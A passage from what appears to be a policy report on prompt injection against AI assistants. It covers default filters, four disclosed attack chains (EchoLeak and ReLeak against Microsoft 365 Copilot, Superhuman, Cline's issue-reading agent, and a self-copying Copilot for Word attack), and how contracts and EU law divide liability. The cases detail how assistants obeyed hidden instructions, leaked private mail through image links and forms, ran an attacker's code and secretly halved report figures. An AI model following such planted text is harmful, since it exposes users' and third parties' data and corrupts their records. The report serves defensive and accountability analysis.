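| Bedrock's prompt attack filter | Customer, who may also have to tag the text | AWS's guide to the filter gives no price | No |
| Prompt Shields | Customer, in the guardrail settings | Microsoft's guide describes no charge for spotlighting beyond extra tokens | Listed as optional |
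| Vetted tool directory | Platform, though customers can add other tools | Varies by platform | Varies by platform |
| Lockdown Mode | User or workspace administrator | User, through lost features | No |
| Anthropic's fetch rule | Comes with the web fetch tool | No charge beyond ordinary tokens | Yes |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Anthropic on individual and team plans; administrators elsewhere at launch | Anthropic on individual and team plans | Yes on individual and team plans |

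A customer who leaves an optional safeguard off will find it hard to blame the platform after an attack. AWS explicitly says that prevention is the customer's job. OpenAI labels some features that connect to the network "Elevated Risk" and argues that users should be able to decide whether to accept risks that the industry has not yet solved.

That is fair to a security team that understands the choice, but less fair to a lettings manager who has never heard of prompt injection. The tenants whose bank details are at risk have no say. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, which is sensible given how much the mode disables, but this leaves most users dependent on OpenAI's other defences.

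People also weaken safeguards that interrupt them. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A customer who turns off a safeguard that the platform turned on has at least made a decision about it, which many customers will never do if the platform leaves it off.

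Users keep some of the risk even with a default. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because auto mode can fail. A platform could reasonably accept responsibility for running its filter properly without promising to pay for every attack that gets past it.

### What would justify turning filters on by default

Whether a filter should be on by default depends on the harm it prevents and the disruption it causes. Ignoring delay and running costs, it is worth using when

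h × c × m × L > f × B

Here h is the share of messages that are hostile, c is the share of hostile messages the filter catches, and m is the chance that the model would have followed one the filter caught. L is the loss from a successful attack, f is the false alarm rate, and B is the loss from a false alarm.

The earlier figures were one hostile email in 100,000, a 90 per cent catch rate and a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent. Suppose that without the filter the model would obey 1 per cent of the hostile emails it catches, and that each successful attack costs £50,000 and each false alarm £1. The filter then prevents 0.45p of harm per email and causes 0.4p of disruption, so it is barely worth having. If one email in 1,000 were hostile, it would prevent 45p of harm per email and would clearly be worth having. But for an assistant that can only write summaries, where a successful attack might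 cost £100, the filter would cause far more disruption than the harm it prevented at the original rate of hostile emails.

The platform doesn't know L, but it can often see which tools the model may call. By default, it could block suspected attacks when a product can send messages, make payments or run code, and only report them for other products. AWS already offers a setting that detects attacks without blocking them. Customers would need to be able to change the default, since a product that sorts phishing reports has to read hostile mail.

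The evidence for such a default is stronger in coding than elsewhere. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and most of the harm may have come from the agent's mistakes rather than from attackers.

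A randomised trial would be much better. A platform could turn its filter on for a random half of a group of consenting customers and send harmless test injections through the real connectors of all of them. If 2 per cent of the injections succeeded without the filter and 1 per cent with it, the trial would need about 2,300 tests in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if tests on the same customer tended to give the same result. Independent testers should write the injections and be free to adapt them to the filter.

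The trial should also measure how many genuine messages the filter blocks, how much delay it adds, and how many customers switch it off. It should record what the model would have done with each injection the filter caught. If the model would have ignored nearly all of them, customers would be putting up with false alarms for very little protection.

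## Who could have stopped four documented attacks

Benchmarks measure how often an attack works, but not who repairs the product afterwards or how long that takes. Researchers and vendors have described four chained attacks in enough detail to establish both. Three were demonstrations, but in the fourth somebody used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding tool with about five million installs.

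The lists below give each link in the attacks, who controlled it, and a defence that would have broken it. The companies later adopted some of these defences. The others are judgements made with hindsight.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's work email and files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). It was a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim could trigger it by asking Copilot an ordinary question, without opening the email or following a link.

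1. The email arrived in the employee's mailbox. The customer could have refused all mail from strangers, but few businesses can work that way.
2. Copilot retrieved the email together with confidential material. Microsoft controlled retrieval and could have kept strangers' mail out of any session that searched private files. Copilot's default configuration exposed users, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, so a customer who had changed nothing was at risk.
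3. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the hostile instructions, as Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, explain. A better classifier might have caught them.
4. The model followed the instructions. OpenAI trained it and Microsoft chose to use it. More training against injection would have made this less likely.
5. Copilot wrote private data into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had software for removing such links, but the attack got around it. A rule that removed every outside address, in whatever form the model wrote it, would have worked.
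6. The address was that of an image, so software requested it automatically and delivered the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft could have blocked images from unknown sites.

Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, about four months after the report. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and told customers they did not need to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft also said that no attacker had used the flaw to reach customers' data.

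Microsoft controlled every step of the EchoLeak chain except the arrival of the email and the training of the model. It did not have to persuade another company to act, and a single patch protected every customer, but the repair still took four months. The last step of the attack was not new either. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of leaks already seen in a dozen products, each with the "lethal trifecta" of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

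The same researchers, who now work for the network security company Cato Networks, attacked Copilot again in 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents three more zero-click leaks. All three started with an email that Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot refused a direct instruction but obeyed a version that looked like a routine business requirement. After that, the data had three ways out:

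- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched it. By then Microsoft had limited the sites from which a user's browser could load images, but as TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains, the limit applied only to the browser.
- Copilot wrote the address into a new document, and a Microsoft background service opened it, sometimes after the chat had ended.
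- Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox for such code blocked outgoing traffic.

The researchers reported these flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Each repair therefore took between 4 and 16 weeks. Cato knew of no customers who had been victims.

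ReLeak makes it harder to rely on blocking data leaks one route at a time. A rule on outgoing data has to cover every service that acts on what the model writes, and their number grows with the product. Only Microsoft had the full list of these services, and a careful customer who read the documentation would have believed that data could not leave the sandbox.

### Superhuman

Superhuman's email app is close to the invented assistant at the property-management firm, since it can search a mailbox and summarise what it finds. The security company PromptArmor tested it shortly after Grammarly, which makes writing software, had acquired Superhuman. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes this chain:

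1. A hostile email arrived in the user's inbox, where it could remain unopened. Only the sender controlled its contents.
2. The user asked for a summary of recent mail, and the assistant put the hostile email into the same prompt as the private ones. Superhuman could have had the model summarise each message in a separate call, so that the hostile one never shared a prompt with the others.
3. The model followed the instructions in the email. The model's vendor could have made this rarer.
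4. The model's answer included an image whose address contained the text of other emails. Superhuman could have refused to display images in the assistant's answers.
5. The user's browser requested the image. Superhuman had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which its app may load material, and this blocked unknown sites. But the list included the Google domain that hosts Google Forms, and a form can accept an answer through a web address. The request therefore submitted the emails to a form the attacker owned. Superhuman could have taken that domain off the list.

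In PromptArmor's tests, one response could leak the full text of several emails, or parts of more than 40. The emails included financial, legal and medical information.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first patch on Tuesday. It released patches for its other products on 18 December. PromptArmor reported further problems on 5 January 2026, and Superhuman released more patches six days later. Superhuman made all these repairs itself, without waiting for a new model.

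Willison (2026) identified the permitted Google domain as the root cause. This complicates the earlier advice to load images only from approved addresses, because anyone can create a Google form, and approving Google's domain also approved the attacker's form. A builder has to consider what strangers can do on an approved site as well as who owns it. Google's part in the chain was minor, because accepting answers through a link is a useful feature and Google had no reason to expect an email assistant to submit a form that way.

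Fixing the list would not have been enough, because Superhuman's assistant could also open any web address to answer questions, which gave an attacker a second way to send data out. A related product, Superhuman Go, read web pages while connected to services such as Gmail and would display images from an attacker's own site.

Grammarly's document assistant displayed images in the same unsafe way but was much less dangerous. It appeared to process only the user's current document and requests, so it would rarely read private data and a stranger's text together. The same display flaw was serious in one product and minor in another because of what each builder let its assistant read.

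### Cline

The Cline case involved more companies, and the attack reached real users. Cline's developers work in public on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug or ask a question. On 21 December 2025 they added an automated agent to read and respond to each new issue. The agent ran on Claude, through software that Anthropic supplies for GitHub.

The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed how an issue could lead to stolen publishing keys. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives Cline's own account. Together they describe seven links:

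1. A stranger opened an issue, and Cline's configuration placed its title in the agent's prompt. Cline had set the agent to run for every GitHub user and could have limited it to trusted contributors.
2. Claude followed instructions in the title. Anthropic controlled the model's resistance to them.
3. Claude ran a command that installed the attacker's code. Cline had given the agent a tool for running commands, although sorting issues required little more than reading files and posting replies.
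4. That code altered the repository's build cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs. GitHub let separate jobs share the cache. It could have isolated them.
5. Cline's nightly release job loaded the altered files. That job held the keys for publishing new versions, so the attacker's code could take them. Cline could have barred cached files from any job with access to publishing keys.
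6. One stolen key remained valid after Cline learned of the problem. Cline could have revoked it.
7. On 17 February 2026, somebody used the key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline could have required each release to prove which approved job had produced it, as it now does.

The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computers of developers who updated over about eight hours. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Rizwan reports that the release contained no malicious code and took no user data, but whoever had the key could have installed something much more harmful.

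The first half of this chain is likely but not established. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the key. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in release jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February, and considered the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the injection "reportedly" happened.

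#### How much each part contributed

Khan tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository with Claude Opus 4.5, and the model complied every time, though Khan does not give the number of tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single strong attack had succeeded against the same model in 4.7 per cent of attempts. The injected request in Khan's tests looked like an installation step of the kind coding agents routinely carry out, and the installer ran the attacker's code before the model could inspect it.

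Anthropic's agent software did what Cline had configured it to do, but it allowed a builder to combine public access with a tool that runs commands. A supplier could block that combination by default or require the builder to confirm it. Aikido, another security company, had published research on this kind of configuration, so Cline was probably not the only project to make the mistake.

Cline's configuration mattered more. Rizwan accepts that giving a model command-line access while it reads public input amounts to giving that access to every GitHub user. If the agent had been able only to read files, the model's failure would have produced only a strange reply to an issue.

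Cline had given the agent's job limited permissions and no publishing keys, which Willison (2026) notes should have limited the damage, but the shared cache undid that separation. GitHub had made cache attacks easier in November 2025, when it began removing old cache entries as soon as a repository exceeded its storage limit instead of once a day. An attacker could now push out the genuine files and replace them within minutes. The registries that distribute code editor extensions added to the risk, because a key for publishing Cline's nightly test version also worked for the main product.

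Cline's slow response made the theft much easier. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only an automatic ticket number. Signs of tampering appeared 30 days after his first report. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after that report, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

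Then Cline deleted the wrong key. Its staff checked a management page that showed no active keys, but the exposed key was not listed there. On 10 February Khan passed on an anonymous message whose sender claimed to have working keys, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all. The release came six days later. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) observes that the attack combined weaknesses that were each well understood. By the end of the attack, the attacker no longer needed the model, so no improvement to it could have helped.

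Cline itself made all the repairs that Rizwan lists. It removed the agent, stopped using cached files in jobs that handle publishing keys, and replaced its long-lived npm key with proof of identity for each release. It now checks that old keys no longer work, and is setting deadlines for answering security reports.

### Copilot for Word

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, reported the self-copying Copilot for Word attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. In his demonstration it halved every financial figure in a quarterly report. Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, describes an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised:

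1. The hostile document enters the company. Staff could refuse outside documents, but people who write reports need them.
2. The document enters the model's prompt. The employee may attach it, or Copilot may find it while searching the employee's files. In one test, Copilot chose it from outside the folder that held the other sources. Microsoft could require approval for each outside source.
3. Word removes colours and font sizes before it passes the text to the model, so white text on a white page becomes as legible to the model as everything else. Microsoft could discard text that a human reader cannot see.
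4. The model treats the hidden instructions as part of the employee's request and changes the figures. OpenAI trained the model, and Microsoft decides which version Word uses. Either could try to make it more resistant.
5. Copilot copies the instructions into the new report in small white type, without telling the employee. Microsoft could forbid Copilot to write invisible text.
6. A colleague uses the new report as a source, and the process begins again. A record of each document's sources would not prevent this, but it would help investigators trace the infection.

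The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) points out that the attack spreads only when somebody drafts or edits with Copilot with an infected document in the prompt. It would therefore spread much more slowly than a worm that emails itself. But infected documents look like ordinary internal reports, which colleagues have good reason to trust.

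Microsoft released its first repair, a new editing feature, on 3 April, four weeks after Måløy's report. It blocked his original wording, but on 9 April he got a differently worded attack through, and Microsoft opened a second case. Microsoft completed the second repair on 14 July by moving Word to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy made the full attack work on the even newer GPT-5.6. He gave Microsoft another two weeks, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, and published on 28 July, 144 days after his report. The attack still worked, and he withheld the exact text.

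Microsoft said it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". It may have addressed the particular prompts he sent, but Måløy's tests show that it had not addressed the general method. Willison (2026) was not surprised that Microsoft had no fix for the whole class of attacks. By early December 2026, news reports had not described one.

According to Måløy, a model has to read a document to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the document has influenced the judgement. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* explains that a separate checker has the same problem because it must be roughly as capable as the model it protects.

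This explains why a model upgrade failed, but some of the other steps in the attack happen outside the model. If Word discarded invisible text, the attacker would have to write instructions that a reader might notice. If Copilot could not write invisible text, the copied instructions would be visible in the new report. Neither rule would be a complete defence, because readers can miss visible instructions in an 80-page document.

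The false figures are harder to prevent, because a tool that drafts reports from other documents has to let those documents influence what it writes. Ordinary software could flag any figure in the draft that appears in none of the sources, and would have caught the halved numbers. But it would also flag every total and percentage that Copilot had correctly calculated, and employees might soon ignore the flags.

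Customers could do little except treat outside documents with suspicion and check Copilot's work. The Hacker News found no CVE and no separate Microsoft advisory for the flaw, so a firm that relied on those channels would not have known to take even these precautions. Microsoft's fixes can also depend on customers. The fix for an earlier flaw that Måløy found in Copilot for Outlook works only if the customer has switched on a label for external senders. The fix for another flaw, in Copilot's memory, reached every customer automatically.

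### Comparing the four cases

None of the companies published the cost of its repairs, so the choice of cheapest repair in this table is an estimate based on the size of the change required.

| Case | Cheapest repair | Time from report to repair | Known harm | View it supports most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Block automatic requests to unknown sites | About four months | None, according to Microsoft | Containment by design |
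| Superhuman | Remove one domain from the approved list and limit web access | Three days to disable the features; 37 to the last patch | None reported | Builder responsibility |
| Cline | Remove the agent's command tool | 39 days to remove the agent; 47 to revoke the stolen key | Unwanted software on developers' computers | Builder responsibility, with duties for other layers |
| Copilot for Word | Block invisible text, which helps only partly | 28 days to the first repair; no complete one after 144 | None reported | Containment by design, though only partly |

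The easiest repair was outside the model in EchoLeak, Superhuman and Cline. In Copilot for Word, software outside the model could make the attack more visible but could not reliably stop a document from corrupting a draft. Response times also favor repairs outside the model. Superhuman disabled its vulnerable features in three days, whereas Microsoft took 96 days to respond to Måløy's second report with a new model, which failed to fix the problem.

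Other Copilot flaws follow the same pattern. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, an account of a talk at a hacking conference, describes an attack chain that used a preview feature to get data out. Microsoft has patched it. Microsoft also wrote in June 2026 that deterministic systems, rather than instructions to the model, should control access to Copilot's memory.

Each repair took little effort, but the companies had to keep making them. Superhuman needed a second round within weeks. Microsoft blocked one route for leaking data after EchoLeak, and researchers found three others the following year. A supporter of vendor responsibility could fairly reply that the only weakness all four attacks shared was that the model followed a stranger's instructions. A model that reliably ignored such instructions would have stopped all four. But Superhuman and Cline had no such model available,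 and both could have changed their own software the day they received the vulnerability report.

The EchoLeak and Copilot for Word attacks don't show whether the builder or the platform should be responsible, because Microsoft was both. They are evidence against the idea that having one company control the layers solves the problem. Microsoft could change nearly everything and still took months, partly because Copilot connects to so many other services.

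The Cline attack offers the best support for dividing duties by layer. Anthropic, GitHub and the extension registries each controlled something that made the attack easier or worse and that Cline could not have changed. But Cline could have stopped the attack at five of its seven steps, and it also left the report unanswered. Under CoSAI's framework, Cline would therefore be accountable for most of the repairs, and Anthropic for the model's behaviour.

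### Why these cases cannot show how common each failure is

Even if researchers had picked these four cases at random, three out of four would be weak evidence, because the true share of attacks with an easy fix outside the model could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent.

Researchers choose well-known products and look for flaws they know how to demonstrate, so these cases are not a random sample. PromptArmor lists earlier disclosures about Slack AI, Writer.com, Notion AI, Hugging Face's chat product and Google's Antigravity, all of which involve stolen data. A leak is easy to prove because the data turns up on the researcher's server. Bounty rules that require demonstrated harm also encourage researchers to look for flaws that are easy to prove.

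Suppose 200 products have a flaw that lets a stranger's text leak data, and another 200 have a flaw that lets it falsify a summary. If researchers publish 20 per cent of the leak flaws and 2 per cent of the summary flaws, the public record will contain 40 of the first and four of the second. A reader would conclude that leak flaws are ten times as common, even though the two flaws are equally common.

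Published attacks may also over-represent flaws that are easy to repair, because researchers usually wait for a vendor's patch before publishing. A flaw with no repair may therefore stay private much longer than one a company can fix in a week. Måløy twice extended his deadline and hesitated over publishing an attack that still worked. Three of the four flaws here had easy repairs, but the proportion may be lower for injection flaws in general.

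### Evidence of attacks outside research

Cline's records are the best first-hand evidence here of a criminal or mischievous attack. The company checked every release on four distribution channels between 21 December 2025 and 17 February 2026 and found one unauthorised version. Khan's tampered jobs and anonymous correspondent suggest that at least one outsider had been active for more than two weeks before that release. None of this shows how many people tried the attack and failed, or how many similar agents on GitHub have been attacked unnoticed.

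Some attempts to influence assistants are commercial. Microsoft has warned about "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. In its hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks one on a blog, and weeks later the company's assistant strongly recommends a particular supplier for a large contract. Such an attack might never appear in a list of security incidents, because the victim gets a confident answer and has no stolen data to discover.

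The web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite measures how often people plant hostile text, but not how often an assistant reads or obeys it. Cline's audit found a successful attack but has no count of attempts. Dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless because they come from different populations.

The absence of known victims in the other three cases is also hard to interpret. Microsoft could search its own records for signs of EchoLeak, but its customers could not check the result themselves. In the Superhuman attack, the browser's request went to a legitimate Google address and would have looked harmless in a firm's network log. A halved figure in a quarterly report would look like an ordinary mistake.

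Platforms could produce a better estimate from their own traffic. They could randomly sample the outside emails and documents that their assistants read, have people check the sample for injections, and record how many injections led to an action the user had not requested. If one email in 100,000 were hostile, a platform would need to check about ten million emails to find 100 attacks, so it would probably use a classifier to pick out suspicious messages and a smaller random sample to estimate how many attacks the classifier had missed.

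## What law and contracts assign to each party

If the contractor's quotation makes the email assistant send tenants' bank details to a thief, the thief is legally responsible but will probably never be found. The tenants will then seek compensation from the companies involved, which have already divided much of the risk among themselves by contract. The standard terms of the large vendors and platforms leave most of that risk with their customers, but they do not bind the tenants, who never signed them. In Europe, the tenants' best claim comes from data protection law, because the new rules on AI and defective products mostly do not cover this kind of loss.

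### Standard contracts with vendors and platforms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make customers responsible for evaluating whether the model's outputs suit their purpose and deciding where a person should review them. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are accurate or error-free. AWS (2026) promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, but does not warrant that the content will be secure.

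OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, contain the most direct terms on agents. They make users responsible for the actions agents take and the content agents share on their behalf, and require users to set limits and review the agent's actions and communications. Users connect outside apps "at your own risk". The terms make no exception for actions caused by a stranger's hidden text.

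All these companies offer some customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the cost of claims by outsiders. The indemnities cover claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. None of those in the table extends to a person whose data leaked through an injection.

| Company | What the customer must do | Limit on damages | Outsiders' claims the customer must cover |
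|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluate outputs and decide where a person should review them | Fees from the previous 12 months | Claims related to inputs, or to certain forbidden uses |
| OpenAI, agreement of May 2025 | Evaluate whether outputs are accurate and appropriate | Payments from the previous 12 months | Claims related to the customer's applications or content, or to use in breach of the agreement |
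| AWS | Configure the service properly and secure its own accounts and content | Payments from the previous 12 months for the service at fault | Claims concerning the customer's or its users' use of the service |

OpenAI replaced the agreement in the table in January 2026. Like the others, the older version excluded indirect losses such as lost profits but, unusually, it lifted that exclusion if OpenAI breached its own security measures. The 12-month limit still applied unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent. A customer would also have had to show that a model following instructions in a stranger's email amounted to a breach of those measures, which is hard to argue if OpenAI's servers and access controls worked as promised.

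The last column of the table matters most for prompt injection. Suppose a tenant sues Anthropic because Claude forwarded the bank details. Anthropic defines inputs as anything the customer or its users submit to the service. The assistant's harness submitted the contractor's email, so the email is arguably the software company's input even though a stranger wrote it. The software company might then have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, and the 12-month limit does not apply to that obligation.

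Anthropic could not rely on the indemnity to the extent that the claim arose from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or "violations of law". The list does not mention negligence in training the model. The software company could argue that negligence is a violation of law, but the wording would also support a reply from Anthropic that the phrase means breaking a statute.

A builder who rents Claude through Bedrock has two contracts. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells its models there under its own terms, with the same 12-month limit. AWS classes these models as third-party content and may tell the vendor about a customer's use of them, but says it will not include the customer's content, such as the contractor's email.

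AWS goes further for a preview service that lets agents make payments. Customers must test and monitor their agents and add safeguards, such as human approval, where appropriate. They are "solely responsible" for the resulting transactions. This is a reasonable way to make builders think about limits before connecting an agent to a wallet, but it also makes them responsible for payments that a better model would have refused to make.

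### Microsoft's condition for copyright cover

An indemnity could reward good security. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, for example, lists what Azure OpenAI Service customers must do for Microsoft to defend them against intellectual property claims over the model's output. For code and open-ended text, they must set Prompt Shields to block the jailbreak attempts it detects. They must also test their product for copied material, keep the report and produce it if they ask Microsoft to defend them.

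A builder can therefore lose its copyright cover by turning off an attack filter, but it gets no cover for an attack that passes through the filter. The condition also mentions only the jailbreak check, not the document check that would examine the contractor's quotation.

Microsoft could offer similar cover for injections. It might cover losses from leaks in products that scan outside documents, restrict outgoing messages and keep logs. Copyright claims are easier to insure, because the vendor chose the training data and the same few defences help every customer. The cost of an injection varies much more between customers, so Microsoft would probably want to cap each claim and charge a different price for each type of product.

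### Reviews that the terms require and the product performs

Contracts that make the user responsible for checking an agent's work assume that a person does the checking. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares what vendors' terms require with what their products do. The study collected 121 items, including the documentation for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven providers. It then followed a code change through nine events, from assigning the task to deploying the code.

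Under Cursor's terms, the user is responsible for evaluating any suggestion before using it. But Cursor's documentation describes an agent that evaluates changes itself and can record an approval for those below a risk threshold that a person sets once. If one of those changes later causes harm, the user is still responsible under the terms.

Two of the four tools require a person to act when new code is merged into the main program, one can approve low-risk changes by itself, and one only advises a review. In the documents Farrag and Saber collected, nothing records that a user carried out the evaluation the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for instance, records that somebody submitted a review but not whether they approved the change.

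This is a study of documents, so it cannot show how often people skip their reviews. Farrag and Saber asked other readers to check eight of their claims that something was missing from the documents, and the readers refuted five. The Cursor finding is stronger because it depends on what Cursor published rather than on what it left out.

Prompt injection makes the mismatch worse because the same hostile text may mislead both the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it. A human reviewer might miss the harm too. Farrag and Saber cite a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft in which only 14 per cent concerned defects. But a person who never saw the change could not have caught it, and it is hard to justify holding them responsible for a review the vendor designed its product to perform.

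### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides companies mainly into providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. If the property-management firm and its tenants are in Ireland, the model vendor is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software company is the provider of an AI system that uses the model, and the firm is a deployer.

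Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the Act has no clear role for whoever builds the harness around a model. They want the party that controls a system and can foresee what it will do to be responsible for assessing it. They are right that the Act has no clear role for a company that only supplies a harness for others to use. The software company in the example does have a role, because it sells a finished assistant under its own name, but the Act requires little of it on security unless the assistant counts as high-risk.

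**General-purpose models.** Since August 2025, Article 53 has required model providers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. The Act's list of minimum contents includes accepted inputs, the technical means of integration and the training data, but does not mention attack success rates. A provider could argue that it had complied without publishing those rates, and a company building on the model could reply that understanding its limitations requires knowing how often such attacks succeed.

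Providers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test such models against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. They describe the attack tests in detail in documentation for the EU's AI Office, but do not have to share that description with builders.

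The Act's introductory text lists theft of the model and circumvention of its safety measures among the risks to consider when providing this protection. This wording fits jailbreaks better than an injection that makes a model forward an email. As Riegler and colleagues note, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model and restrict the model's availability.

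**High-risk systems.** Article 15 addresses prompt injection much more directly, because it requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Riegler and colleagues point out that the Act also requires these systems to be robust without defining robustness in a testable way. An attack success rate of 0.1 per cent might satisfy one regulator and not another.

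The EU has postponed these rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

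An assistant that summarises mail for a lettings office is not on the Act's high-risk list, and Farrag and Saber find nothing in the Act's classification that would put coding agents there either. The main European rule on resisting attacks therefore does not cover two of the products that researchers attack most often.

**When a company's role changes.** The firm could become a provider without intending to. If it started using the email assistant to rank job applicants, it would change the product's purpose to a high-risk one, and Article 25 would give it the provider's duties. The firm would then have to secure the system against candidates who hid instructions in their CVs. The software company would have to cooperate with the firm, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its product.

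The threshold for becoming the provider of a general-purpose model is much higher. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a model usually becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Writing a system prompt or connecting a mailbox falls far below that threshold.

AWS tells customers that they are responsible for complying with AI laws, including the AI Act. This is true of the customers' own duties, but no contract can transfer the duties that the Act places on a model's provider. The Act provides for fines but gives injured people no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

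### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives people a right to compensation. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over a network. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. Liability is not reduced when an outsider contributes to the harm, for instance by exploiting a security weakness, so a builder could not escape a claim by blaming the person who wrote a hostile email.

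Vendors will not be able to rely on some common defences. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product, but researchers have written about prompt injection since 2022. Warnings help only to a degree, because listing everything that might go wrong with a defective product does not make it safe. A system card that reports a high attack success rate would therefore not protect a vendor by itself.

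The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product, if the product's maker controlled how the component was integrated. A hosted model is plausibly a component of the email assistant. But a component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the larger product. The model vendor would argue that the defect was the software company's decision to let the assistant both read strangers' mail and send messages, and might well succeed.

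Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can make a similar presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. This would help people who cannot inspect a model or read its logs.

The directive's main weakness for victims of prompt injection is its list of damage.

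| Result of an injection | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A personal assistant deletes a family's photographs | Yes, as destruction of private data |
| A home assistant turns off the heating and frozen pipes flood a flat | Yes, as damage to property |
| A tenant develops a medically recognised psychological illness after a leak | Yes, as personal injury |
| A stranger obtains a tenant's bank details | No, if the only harm is the loss of privacy |
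| A thief uses the details to take money from the tenant's account | Probably not, as a purely financial loss |
| A coding agent wipes a company's database | No, because only people can claim and the data is professional |

Most of the attacks that researchers publish steal data, so the directive would do little for their victims.

The new rules' starting date will also cause arguments. For example, an assistant might go on sale in 2025 and switch to a new model in 2027. If a court considered the switch a substantial modification, the new rules would probably apply to a product most customers thought of as old. Vendors replace hosted models often enough for the question to arise soon.

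### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected hardware and software sold in the EU. It would apply to the email assistant if customers installed it on a phone or computer, and would also cover the remote processing that the software company designed for the app. The Act generally does not cover a service that runs entirely in a web browser. It is less clear how far it covers a model that another company hosts, because the software company did not design that model.

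Most of the Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the ways attackers can reach them and reduce the effects of an incident. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a threat can exploit, and a model's susceptibility to hidden instructions fits that definition well. Read literally, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could keep every email assistant off the market. Regulators will more likely look at the manufacturer's risk assessment and ask whether the manufacturer limited what a successful injection could do.

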